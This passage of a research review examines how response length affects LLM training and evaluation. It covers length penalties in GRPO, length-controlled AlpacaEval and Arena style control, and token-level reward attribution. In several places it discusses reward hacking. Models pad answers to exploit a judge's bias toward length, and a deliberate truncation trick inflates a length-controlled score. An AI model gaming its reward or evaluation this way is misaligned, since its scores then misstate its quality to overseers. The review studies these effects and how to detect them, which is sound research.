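| | Version with shorter reasoning | Version with longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 10 right | 8 right, 2 scattered |
| Problem B | 9 right, 1 other | 7 right, 3 scattered |
| Problem C | 2 right, 5 agree on a wrong answer, 3 scattered | 4 right, 6 scattered |
| Sample accuracy | 21/30 = 70% | 19/30 = 63% |
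| Mode accuracy | 2/3 = 67% | 3/3 = 100% |
| Mode leakage | 20% | 37% |

The version with longer reasoning is less reliable on problems A and B, but on C it avoids the wrong answer that the other version gives most often. A user who asks once is better off with shorter reasoning, while one who asks ten times and takes the most common answer is better off with longer reasoning. Asking the shorter-reasoning version more often wouldn't fix problem C, because its most common answer would still be wrong.

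The real models behaved much like this. Mode accuracy generally kept rising with length after sample accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall, and mode leakage rose too. On MATH-500, leakage for two of the three models was lowest near the length with the best sample accuracy. The samples hadn't settled on an answer at shorter lengths, and at longer ones they increasingly differed from the most common answer, even though that answer was right more often than at shorter lengths.

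Extra reasoning can move a model towards the right answer and still lower its score. Most published accuracy figures are averages over single answers, so that reasoning would look wasted in them.

As in human-feedback training, though, a length penalty also changes which responses the model learns from, and that alone might make its answers less varied.

### The method of restraint matters more than the length

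Li and colleagues restrain length by rescaling the reward. For a response of length ℓ in a group with average length ℓ̄, they use

new reward = reward / (1 + α · ℓ/ℓ̄)

With α = 0.33, the setting used for maths, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.75 at average length, 0.86 at half that length, and 0.60 at twice that length. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length, so the model can't gain by giving up early.

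They compared this with ordinary GRPO and with three other ways of limiting length, all after 800 steps. Each cell shows accuracy, with average length in tokens in brackets.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 41.0% (12,885) | 87.2% (5,788) |
| Hard limit of 4K tokens | 32.5% (3,419) | 86.5% (1,438) |
| Hard limit of 8K tokens | 34.8% (6,684) | 87.6% (2,918) |
| Penalty relative to the spread of lengths | 41.3% (10,412) | 60.5% (1,265) |
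| Rescaled reward | 44.0% (8,760) | 88.7% (2,405) |

The rescaled reward shortened AIME responses by about a third, and accuracy rose by three points. Lowering α to 0.2 or 0.1 made responses longer with little or no consistent gain in accuracy, while raising it to 1 made responses even shorter but lost much of the benefit of training. Li and colleagues suggest that rescaling beats ordinary GRPO because shorter responses concentrate the learning signal on the steps that matter, but they didn't test this directly.

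The penalty in the fourth row failed badly. It divides each response's distance from the average length by the standard deviation of the group's lengths. On easy questions the lengths are nearly equal, so the standard deviation is close to zero and a few extra tokens bring a severe penalty. The model learned to skip steps it needed. When asked to rotate 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, it wrote a single line of faulty working and answered −2i.

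Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, obtained a very different result with the same kind of 1.5-billion-parameter model. They intervened only on questions where every sampled response was right. If one of those responses was more than three standard deviations longer than average, they cut it off at that point and scored it again. The shortened response usually lacked a final answer, so it counted as wrong and training discouraged it. They also capped responses at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens during training and added measures to stabilize training. With the lower cap, their model scored 89.2% on MATH-500 with an average of 1,249 tokens.

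Two models trained from the same starting point both averaged about 1,250 tokens per problem on the same test, but one scored 60.5% and the other 89.2%. Average length appears to be a poor predictor of accuracy when training methods differ. If a study finds that shorter responses are less accurate, the cause may be the method used to shorten them.

For their chat runs with a reward model, Li and colleagues had to set α about 250 times lower, at 0.00133. In both settings, they looked for the strongest penalty that would almost never make training discourage a top-scoring response of average length. Reward model scores are closely spaced, so this penalty had to be small. In the chat runs, length rose and then fell as the reward levelled off, whereas under ordinary GRPO it kept growing. In both RLHF and RLVR, the model could therefore match or exceed the accuracy or judged quality of ordinary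 training with far fewer tokens.

### Why some extra tokens should help

There is good theoretical reason to expect some reasoning to be useful, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. Each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. A model with 40 layers can therefore carry out at most 40 dependent stages of computation before it outputs a token. Writing down an intermediate result lets it apply the 40 stages again.

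A model's layers do many operations in parallel, so some long calculations, such as adding up a list, need only a few stages. Other calculations, such as running a program in which every step depends on the one before, have no known shortcut. Most complexity theorists believe that no small, fixed number of parallel stages can handle every problem like this. If they are right, a model that has to answer immediately must fail on some problems that it could solve by writing enough steps.

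The argument shows that extra tokens can add useful computation, but not that they will. In one example from Shrivastava and colleagues, the GRPO-trained model computed the area of a triangle six times and a model trained to be more concise computed it once, yet both answered 468.

Prompting provides some direct evidence. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested models on HiToM, which requires tracking what one character believes about another's beliefs, up to four levels deep. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 66.5% to 72.3%. With Qwen3-32B's built-in reasoning mode switched off, the same request raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 64.7%. Neither model received additional training, so the gains came from the prompt and the steps it produced.

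More reasoning seemed to hurt on the same test. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. On two other tests of social reasoning, the setting made almost no difference. The team also made Qwen3-8B answer after 1,500 tokens of reasoning, and it scored 70.6%, compared with 48.1% when they let it continue.

These results may reflect the token limit more than the reasoning. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, and a model still reasoning at that point never gives an answer. DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens. If the cap also applied to o3, higher effort would have left more of its responses unfinished. o3 also dates from 2025, so its results are weak evidence about how current frontier models respond to higher effort settings.

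Wu and colleagues provide better evidence that a larger budget helps. They trained models of three sizes with their two length caps, then let every model write up to 32,768 tokens during testing. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, with average response length in brackets.

| Model size | Before this training | 4K cap | 8K cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 30.0% (15,498) | 43.1% (3,342) | 52.2% (5,151) |
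| 7B | 55.1% (13,088) | 54.8% (2,958) | 62.6% (4,903) |
| 32B | 72.4% (10,299) | 65.3% (2,622) | 73.2% (4,151) |

The higher cap added between 8 and 9 points at every size, and between 5 and 7 on AIME 2025. It added less than one point on the easier MATH-500. With the lower cap, the largest model ended up worse on AIME than before training, so it had probably lost reasoning that it needed. A tight cap also stops a model from learning from any solution that doesn't fit, which could explain some of the loss.

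Even the models trained with the higher cap used less than half as many tokens as before. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed more than 3,300 tokens per AIME question to reach its best accuracy, but far fewer than 15,500.

### Which part of the growth was useful?

The evidence that longer responses improve accuracy is strongest for hard problems, up to a length usually well short of where unrestrained training ends. There is almost no evidence that they help on problems a model already solves. Wu and colleagues tracked questions that their model answered correctly on every attempt before training. Responses to these questions still got longer, both during reinforcement learning and when the team instead trained the same starting model on example solutions. Accuracy was already at its maximum, so the extra tokens couldn't have raised it.

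Those questions also produced no advantages in GRPO, so the model must have picked up the habit elsewhere. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often start a new round of checking, became more common on hard questions and, to a lesser extent, on easy ones. Wu and colleagues argue that a model learns to hesitate where it helps and then hesitates everywhere. The rise in these words fits that account but doesn't prove it.

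Phi-4-reasoning-plus allows a rough estimate of how much of the extra reasoning is useful. Shrivastava and colleagues retrained its starting model with group filtered policy optimization (GFPO). In the version that shortened responses most, the model writes 16 responses to each question and learns only from the eight with the most reward per token. The table compares this version with ordinary GRPO, with average length in brackets.

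| Test | Before RL | GRPO | GFPO, reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 64.2% (10,900) | 72.4% (14,800) | 69.5% (12,000) |
| AIME 2024 | 72.2% (10,100) | 77.7% (13,300) | 76.4% (10,600) |
| Omni-MATH | 84.7% (9,600) | 86.0% (12,700) | 87.4% (10,100) |
| GPQA (science) | 67.0% (6,600) | 67.5% (10,700) | 68.5% (7,500) |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.7% (10,300) | 56.7% (13,900) | 57.0% (11,000) |

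On science and coding questions, which weren't part of the training, GRPO added around 4,000 tokens per response and hardly changed accuracy. On AIME 2025, GRPO added 3,900 tokens and 8.2 points. GFPO gained 5.3 points with 1,100 extra tokens, so at most 2.9 of GRPO's points depended on its other 2,800 tokens.

The 2.9-point difference may be real. Shrivastava and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between GRPO and any version of GFPO, but a test with 30 questions could easily miss a difference of this size. All nine versions scored below GRPO on AIME 2025, by between 1.6 and 3.9 points. These aren't nine independent pieces of evidence, because every version was compared with the same GRPO model, which may have scored high by luck. Still, we would expect this pattern if the last few thousand tokens helped a little on the hardest test.

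The savings may not carry over to other training setups. Nohara and colleagues tried a simpler version of GFPO, which keeps the eight shortest of 16 responses, on two smaller models. Responses grew longer with it than without it. The team suspects that discarding the longest responses also discards the long wrong answers that training needs to discourage. Another difference is that Shrivastava and colleagues' reward already favoured short right answers, so filtering may not have produced all of the savings in their runs.

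## What can a length-controlled evaluation show, and when does it mislead?

Training one model to several lengths is expensive, and researchers can't do it to a model they don't control. More often, they take finished answers and a judge's verdicts on them, then estimate statistically what the verdicts would have been if the answers had been equally long. The best-known method comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024).

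### The regression behind AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions of the kind people give a chatbot. In the 2024 version, the tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer, and the raw win rate is the average of those probabilities.

Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For one instruction, it predicts

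P(judge prefers the tested model) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ )

The model term θ is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, d is how much longer the tested model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the strength of the link between length and winning. Tanh flattens out, so an answer one standard deviation longer counts as 0.76 and an answer two standard deviations longer counts as only 0.96. In the instruction term, γ is the instruction's difficulty for the baseline and ψ is how much the tested model's advantage depends on that difficulty.

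To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions.

Suppose θ is 0.2, φ is 1, the instruction term is zero, and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term contributes 0.76, so the raw win rate is σ(0.96), or 72%. Without that term it is σ(0.2), or 55%. A second model with the same θ but answers one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's would have a raw win rate of 36%, and removing the length term would also bring it to 55%.

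Correcting for length changed some models' scores and rankings substantially. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, went from a 15.8% win rate to 30.2% and climbed 20 places on the leaderboard. Open models trained with RLHF fell the most, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

They estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, from all the models together, and then fit the other terms for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the existing scores. But fitting each model separately also means that φ is estimated from a single model's answers, which is a weakness.

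### How well it worked in 2024

Dubois and colleagues first checked whether a model could still raise its score just by writing more. They asked several models to be as concise as possible while keeping the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: normal | Raw: detailed | Controlled: concise | Controlled: normal | Controlled: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
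| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral and fairly well for GPT-4 Turbo. It did much less for Claude 2.1, where the gap between the concise and detailed versions narrowed only from 15.2 points to 12.1. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, because a model told to be concise can leave out something useful.

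They also compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with the one from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. Correcting for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though with so few models this is suggestive rather than conclusive (p = 0.07). The closer match suggests that length swayed GPT-4 Turbo more than it swayed people. It doesn't show that the correction removed all the influence of length, because Arena's voters like long answers too.

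### Cutting answers short to raise the score

A correction that credits short answers creates a different way to game the evaluation. Dubois and colleagues truncated nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length.

The truncated answers lost, and the raw win rate was 3.7%. Because the model lost when its answers were short and won when they matched the baseline's length, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The length-controlled score was therefore 25.9%. But only the best answers were left at full length, so they are weak evidence of how the others would have done.

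As a defence, Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large values of φ, so that the fit attributes poor results to the model term first and only the remainder to length. This cut the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. A simpler correction, which averages the win rates for longer and shorter answers, did far worse, with the same trick raising its score by 40.8 points.

A model could show a similar pattern without cheating. If it gave a one-line refusal whenever a question was too hard for it, its short answers would lose and its long answers would win.

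### What evaluators use now

The official AlpacaEval leaderboard still ranks models by length-controlled win rate, according to *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026). Arena-Hard v2, a later set of difficult prompts, has a built-in length correction. Weng and colleagues applied this correction to their Qwen3-4B models, keeping the answers and the judge's verdicts fixed. On the hard prompts, their length-restrained model's score dropped from 20.4 to 17.3, still slightly above the ordinarily trained model's 16.6.

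Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses a related method called style control. Its rankings come from a Bradley–Terry model, which scores whole models with the formula that reward models use for single responses. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for the number of tokens, headers, bold phrases and lists. The length term starts from

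(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini then fell below most of the frontier models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length mattered much more than formatting. In a later version that also covered emojis and tone, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives a coefficient of 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headers.

Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena estimates one length effect for all models. A single developer can't shift that estimate much by truncating answers, but it will be wrong for any model whose long answers are unusually padded or good. It can also be wrong for a whole type of task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the search leaderboard went back to ranking without style control by default, because style had different effects there.

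Since July 2026, Arena users can also switch on a ranking that gives factual accuracy a 25% weight. Arena extracts the checkable claims from each answer and has search agents verify them. It added this ranking because style control only estimates how much presentation sways voters and can't detect mistakes in a long answer that wins a vote. In ordinary chat, models averaged five checkable claims per response, and 87% were true. The score uses the average truth of the claims, so adding equally reliable claims doesn't change it, even though the longer answer contains more false ones.

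### The same base model with a checker or a reward model

The most useful recent test of these corrections is *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts at a time. Each run used either maths problems or chat prompts, and the reward came from either a program that checked the answer or the Skywork reward model. The runs were otherwise nearly identical.

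The table gives results on AlpacaEval, judged by Qwen2-72B. Lengths are medians. The range in the second row covers two runs with a checker, one on maths and one on questions from many subjects.

| Training prompts and reward | Tokens per answer | Raw win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 668 | not reported | 4.3% |
| Maths, checker | 434–440 | 30.8% | 29.9% |
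| Maths, reward model | 400 | 33.2% | 34.3% |
| Half maths and half chat, reward model | 665 | 68.1% | 54.0% |
| Chat, reward model | 729 | 68.8% | 61.2% |

Training with the checker, or with the reward model on maths, shortened chat answers by about a third. Answers became longer than the base model's only after training with the reward model on chat prompts, so the lengthening depended on the prompts as well as the reward.

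None of the runs changed response length much on MATH500. The base model's median was 466 tokens, and the trained models' medians ranged from 433 to 557. Yet accuracy rose from 71.6% to 79.8% after training on maths with the checker, and to 79.2% after training on chat with the reward model. The training weighted every token equally and set PPO's λ to 1, which removes two known ways the algorithm itself can lengthen responses. It also capped responses at 3,072 tokens and didn't use the model's thinking mode, so the result doesn't show how a long chain of thought would have developed.

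On Arena-Hard, the chat-trained model won 79.4% of comparisons and the maths-trained model won 64.2%. With style control, they won 77.0% and 62.8%, so the gap narrowed only from 15.2 points to 14.2. Yin and colleagues conclude that the gap isn't an artifact of length or style.

As with length matching, a gain that survives controls for length and markdown could still come from other features. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that preference models also favour links and emojis, which Arena's original style control left out. A reward model and a judge may share other preferences that nobody has thought to measure.

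The choice of judge mattered much more here than the style correction did. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Qwen2-72B as the judge, the two models scored 40.5% and 32.8% on Arena-Hard, which halved the gap between them. The ranking stayed the same, which is somewhat reassuring.

The maths results are better evidence that training on chat with a reward model improved more than style, because a program checks those answers. Yin and colleagues also looked at why answers were wrong, and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% of problems.

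The models in the last two rows of the table have nearly the same raw win rate, but length control lowers the score of the one with shorter answers by 14 points and the other's by less than 8. This can happen because AlpacaEval's correction depends on how strongly length is linked to winning within a model's own answers, rather than on the model's average length. That link was apparently stronger in the mixed run. The correction can also change quickly during training. It lowered the chat-trained model's score by 13 points after 10 passes over the chat data but by less than 8 after 15, so the length-controlled score rose faster than the raw one. It would be risky to read much into a difference of a few points between two length-controlled scores.

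### When the extra length produces the right answer

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, meaning that changing the model changes the length of the answer, which in turn changes the judge's verdict. They want to measure only the part of the model's effect that doesn't pass through length, which statisticians call the controlled direct effect. Excluding the effect of length makes sense if the judge's preference for longer answers is a mistake, but much less sense if the outcome is a correct answer and the extra tokens are the reasoning that produced it.

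Suppose a model solves 40% of problems when it reasons briefly and 80% when it reasons at length, both before and after training. Training only makes it reason at length more often.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 32 right of 80 | 8 right of 20 |
| Long reasoning | 16 right of 20 | 64 right of 80 |
| All responses | 48% | 72% |

Accuracy rises by 24 points overall but doesn't change at any given length, so a length-controlled comparison shows no gain. If longer reasoning causes the higher accuracy, the model's users get the full 24-point gain, but controlling for length removes all of it from the measured result.

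Now suppose that "right" in the table means "preferred by a judge who likes long answers". The numbers are the same, so the controlled gain is still zero, but this time zero is the correct conclusion. You can't distinguish the two cases by running a regression on this table. You need to know whether length makes answers better or only makes the judge prefer them, and the best way to find out is to run experiments that change length directly.

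Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang concede much of this. They describe their analysis as observational and call length a confounder, meaning something that affects the outcome and differs between models. As an example of what the analysis could miss, they give a chain-of-thought explanation, which may make an answer both longer and better.

I think the fair reading of a length-controlled score is therefore a narrow one.

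### When hard questions make answers longer

An evaluation that doesn't adjust for difficulty can make useful reasoning look harmful. In this second invented case, one model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions and tends to write more on the hard ones.

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 right of 80 (90%) | 19 right of 20 (95%) |
| Hard questions | 4 right of 20 (20%) | 24 right of 80 (30%) |
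| All questions | 76% | 43% |

Long reasoning does better on easy questions and better on hard ones, yet over all the questions it seems to cost 33 points.

Matching by length alone can also create a false gain. For example, a test might have equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, which a model gets right 90%, 60% and 20% of the time. Before training, the model writes short answers to the easy and medium questions and long answers to the hard ones, so 75% of its short answers and 20% of its long ones are right. Training then makes it write long answers to the medium questions too, with no effect on its accuracy on any question. Now 90% of its short answers and 40% of its long ones are right. Accuracy has risen by 15 points among short answers and 20 points among long ones, although the model gets as many questions right as before.

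AlpacaEval's instruction term gives some protection against this. Dubois and colleagues included it mainly to make the estimates more precise, but it also keeps the fit from attributing all the effects of an instruction's difficulty to length. However, the term is only one number per instruction and describes difficulty for the baseline, so a question that is unusually hard for the tested model can still distort the length effect.

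### Too little overlap, or the wrong curve

A regression can produce an estimate even when the data can't support one. Suppose the tested model's answers average 1,000 tokens more than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 300. The length feature for an answer 700 tokens longer is tanh(700/300), or about 0.98, so the feature is close to 1 for almost every instruction. The data then determine the sum of θ and φ but barely constrain their separate values.

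If θ and φ sum to 0.96, then θ = 0.2 with φ = 0.76 fits about as well as θ = 0.96 with φ = 0. The first gives a controlled win rate of 55%, the second 72%. The penalty that protects against truncation favours small values of φ, so it pushes the estimate toward 72%. A model whose responses are always much longer than the baseline's may therefore get too small a correction. Matching responses by length bucket also suffers from this lack of overlap, but the empty buckets make it visible.

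The shape of the curve also matters. AlpacaEval's length term depends on the difference in tokens, so going from 20 tokens to 40 counts the same as going from 500 to 520. Arena's depends on the ratio, so going from 20 to 40 counts the same as going from 500 to 1,000, which seems more sensible for very short answers. Neither formula allows for a judge who likes more detail up to a point and dislikes it after that. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) smooths over bins of length instead, on the grounds that any particular curve is hard to justify in advance.

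*Pinned and Still Unstable* shows that the ranking of models under length control can depend on the judge and the correction. It compares models on AlpacaEval with three judges, using the raw win rate and two length-controlled ones. Qwen3-Next-80B still beat the larger Qwen3-235B under every judge and win rate, even though it wrote longer answers.

Even a well-fitted curve may not measure the effect of length. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) studied why two Gemma judges gave some texts different scores, and found that length was among the strongest predictors of the gap. But when another model shortened 24 of the texts by about 30%, keeping the technical claims and numbers, the gap hardly changed (+0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.21). Length predicted where the judges differed but did not cause the difference, which a regression alone could not have shown.

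It isn't clear what counts as the same answer at a different length. Cutting an answer can remove padding or an argument, and lengthening one means writing filler. *Judging the Judges* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own test of length bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longer versions, so a judge that rejected them might have been reacting to bad filler rather than to their length.

### Which tokens should the correction count?

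The choice of length measure matters more for reasoning models. Suppose a judge sees only two 300-token answers, but one model wrote 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before its answer and the baseline wrote none.

The length difference is zero when only the answer is counted, so the correction doesn't change the comparison. Counting the reasoning as well makes the difference 5,000 tokens, and the regression may then attribute some or all of the reasoning's benefit to length. The answer-only count is the right one for judging quality, but it leaves out the compute used for reasoning, which could be large, so evaluators should report the reasoning tokens separately rather than subtract them from the score.

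Users notice hidden reasoning through the wait it causes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for loading time separately from response length and markdown, which at least separates impatience from a preference for long answers.

Separating working from padding is harder when a model puts its working in the answer, as Yin and colleagues' models did. A reader who asked for a proof needs most of those tokens, while one who asked for a number may need none. A single length term treats working and padding alike, so an evaluator would have to look at what the tokens contain to separate them.

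## What does dividing a reward model's score among tokens reveal?

A length-controlled score treats every token in an answer alike. To see which tokens raised a reward model's score, researchers can divide the score among them. If the score kept rising while the text added nothing, that would suggest that the reward model favours length itself. However, the available methods were developed to speed up training, and they can divide the same answer's score very differently.

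### Scoring an answer one token at a time

A reward model usually computes its score from the features at an answer's last token. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply the same final layer at every earlier token too. The features at a token depend only on the text up to that point, so one pass over the answer gives a score for every prefix, meaning the prompt plus the answer so far. The prefix reward difference of token t is the change in score when that token is included:

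dₜ = R(prompt, tokens 1 to t) − R(prompt, tokens 1 to t − 1)

When we add up the differences, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel:

d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T = R(prompt, full answer) − R(prompt alone)

The score of the bare prompt is the same for every answer to it, so subtracting it doesn't change which answer scores higher.

In an invented example, a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. The reward model scores the bare prompt −0.5 and each of two answers 1.5, leaving 2.0 to divide among each answer's tokens. The table shows the sum of the differences within each sentence.

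| Direct answer | Difference | Drawn-out answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boil it for ten minutes. | 1.7 | Eggs are a popular breakfast. | 0.5 |
| Start timing once the water boils. | 0.2 | Getting the timing right matters. | 0.5 |
| Then cool it in cold water. | 0.1 | Ten minutes gives a firm yolk. | 0.5 |
| Enjoy your egg! | 0.0 | So timing really is important. | 0.5 |

The direct answer gets nearly all of its score from the tokens that answer the question. In the drawn-out answer, the sentence with the cooking time scores no higher than the remark about breakfast. This reward model seems to add half a point for each sentence regardless of its content, so a language model trained on it would probably learn to write more sentences.

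That isn't proof, because the remark about breakfast may have scored well for its friendly tone. The score after two sentences may also reflect what usually follows such an opening, so it may already include credit for the cooking time before it appears. A steady climb is also what we'd expect from a good answer in which every sentence helps, such as a list of symptoms to watch for.

### What RED tested

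Ordinary PPO assigns the reward model's whole score to the last token. RED instead gives each token the change in score it produces, so that training can identify helpful tokens sooner. In theory, this leaves the training goal unchanged. By a standard result on potential-based reward shaping, the best possible model stays the same when each token's reward is increased by the change in some function of the text so far. If padding raises the total score, it therefore still does so under RED, and the language model may learn to pad sooner.

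Li, Li and colleagues trained three base models on Nectar, a set of chat prompts, and on TL;DR, which asks for summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the average reward and, in brackets, the percentages of comparisons with the starting model that each trained model won and lost. GPT-4 judged the comparisons.

| Base model and dataset | Ordinary PPO | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, Nectar | 1.46 (33.5 won, 31.5 lost) | 3.48 (59.5 won, 20.5 lost) |
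| Llama 3 8B, Nectar | 3.97 (38.0 won, 25.5 lost) | 5.63 (44.5 won, 31.5 lost) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Nectar | 4.16 (28.5 won, 22.0 lost) | 4.50 (33.5 won, 28.5 lost) |
| Llama-7B, TL;DR | 0.218 (56.5 won, 41.5 lost) | 0.222 (65.5 won, 32.5 lost) |
| Llama 3 8B, TL;DR | 1.88 (79.0 won, 19.5 lost) | 1.99 (78.5 won, 21.5 lost) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TL;DR | 0.62 (61.5 won, 30.5 lost) | 1.67 (67.0 won, 23.0 lost) |

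RED raised the reward in all six cases. The margin of wins over losses grew clearly in only three of them and changed by less than three points in the others. More efficient training can also mean raising an imperfect score more efficiently. These results don't include answer lengths, so the extra reward could have come from longer answers, better answers or both.

The team also tried a task with two learned scores, one for helpfulness and one for harm. With Llama-7B and the RLOO algorithm, which compares each response with the average of the others, dividing the scores among tokens raised helpfulness from 1.33 to 2.27. It also worsened the harm score, which rose from 0.85 to 2.05.

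Another experiment shows why better training results can't confirm that the token rewards are accurate. Li, Li and colleagues added random noise to each token's reward, with the same spread as the rewards, and adjusted the last token to keep the total unchanged. About half the variation between tokens was then noise, yet training still beat ordinary PPO. This tolerance for noise is useful when training a model with RED, but a detector would need accurate rewards for individual tokens.

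### Dividing by attention, or by replacing tokens

In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) divide the score among tokens according to attention instead. A language model's attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes to the features at the current one. Their method, attention-based credit, takes the weights that the reward model's last layer uses when computing the final score, averages them, and rescales them to add up to 1. A token with 10% of the attention gets 10% of the score.

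Every token's share therefore has the same sign as the total. If an answer scores 2.0, even a sentence that lowered the score gets a positive share. Prefix reward differences can be negative, so they can at least show where the score fell. *SCAR* (2025) calls attention weights a heuristic proxy for importance and proposes Shapley values, which credit each piece of text with its average contribution across different combinations of the other pieces.

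Chan and colleagues found that attention-based credit made training faster and more stable in three settings. In the *RED* experiments, it did worse than ordinary PPO on Nectar, with an average reward of −0.43 for Llama-7B and 2.48 for Llama 3 8B. It also earned less reward than PPO on TL;DR, but with Llama-7B it beat the starting model in 60.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 56.5% for PPO.

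A more recent method replaces tokens. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the drop in score when a "null" token with no content takes its place. Computing this exactly would take one pass of the reward model per token, so they estimate it for all tokens at once from the gradient:

influence of token i ≈ (gradient of the score at token i) · (embedding of token i − embedding of the null token)

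The scores came from a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution separately. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0% on seven maths benchmarks after GRPO with an answer checker alone. The average was 50.6% when every token also received its step's score, and 53.8% when the more influential tokens received a larger share of that score.

Average accuracy depended heavily on the choice of null token. It was 53.8% with the padding token but 50.3% with the marker that ends a turn in a conversation, slightly worse than not dividing the step's score at all. Accuracy was also higher when the method ignored whether a token had raised or lowered the score (53.8% against 52.6%). The version that trains best therefore leaves out information needed to detect padding in a response.

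These methods can disagree completely about a preference for length. Suppose a reward model's score is simply 0.01 times the number of tokens, so a 200-token answer scores 2.0. Prefix reward differences correctly give every token 0.01. Attention-based credit divides the 2.0 according to the attention weights, whatever they happen to be. Measuring influence by replacing tokens gives every token zero, because replacement leaves the length unchanged, so this method misses the length preference entirely.

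No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have validated any token-level reward as a detector of length exploitation. Recent detectors of reward hacking use other evidence: *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) monitors the reward model's internal representations during training, and *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) measures how much reasoning effort a model uses. To validate token-level rewards, researchers would need to test whether the scores differ between padding and useful extra sentences, using a set of answers that includes both and in which people have already marked the padding.

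### The token rewards inside direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, but it produces token rewards as a by-product. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward implied by the trained model is

implicit reward = β · log( π(answer) / π_ref(answer) ) = Σₜ β · log( π(token t) / π_ref(token t) )

Here π is the probability under the trained model, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. This reward is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer has more terms. If training made every token 5% more probable and β is 0.1, each token adds about 0.0049. An answer of 100 tokens then has a reward of 0.49, and one of 200 tokens has a reward of 0.98.

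*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for an optimally trained model, each term in this sum equals the token's own reward plus the change in expected future reward. A token that commits the model to a good solution therefore gets credit for what usually follows. The paper also shows that many different token rewards lead to the same optimal model, so the preferences can't determine which of them is the real one. It claims only that DPO can do "some type of credit assignment".

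Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) were the first to study length exploitation in DPO, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two datasets in which the answers people preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected. The averages were 79.6 and 75.7 tokens in Anthropic's conversations, and 37.9 and 35.2 in TL;DR. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

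To prevent this, the team subtracted α from the reward for every token. The training loss normally compares the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, and the penalty adds

α · (length of preferred answer − length of rejected answer)

to that comparison. When the preferred answer is longer, the gap already looks large and the model learns less from the pair. When the preferred answer is shorter, the model learns more. Models trained with this penalty and a small β wrote answers about as long as those of models held close to the starting model by a large β. GPT-4 preferred the penalised models' answers more often, by close to 20% on the conversations and 15% on TL;DR.

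Park and colleagues also tracked answer length and win rate during training on the conversations. Under ordinary DPO, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and the win rate peaked there. With the penalty, length hardly rose at first and the win rate kept improving, which suggests that easy gains from length had kept the model from learning more useful features.

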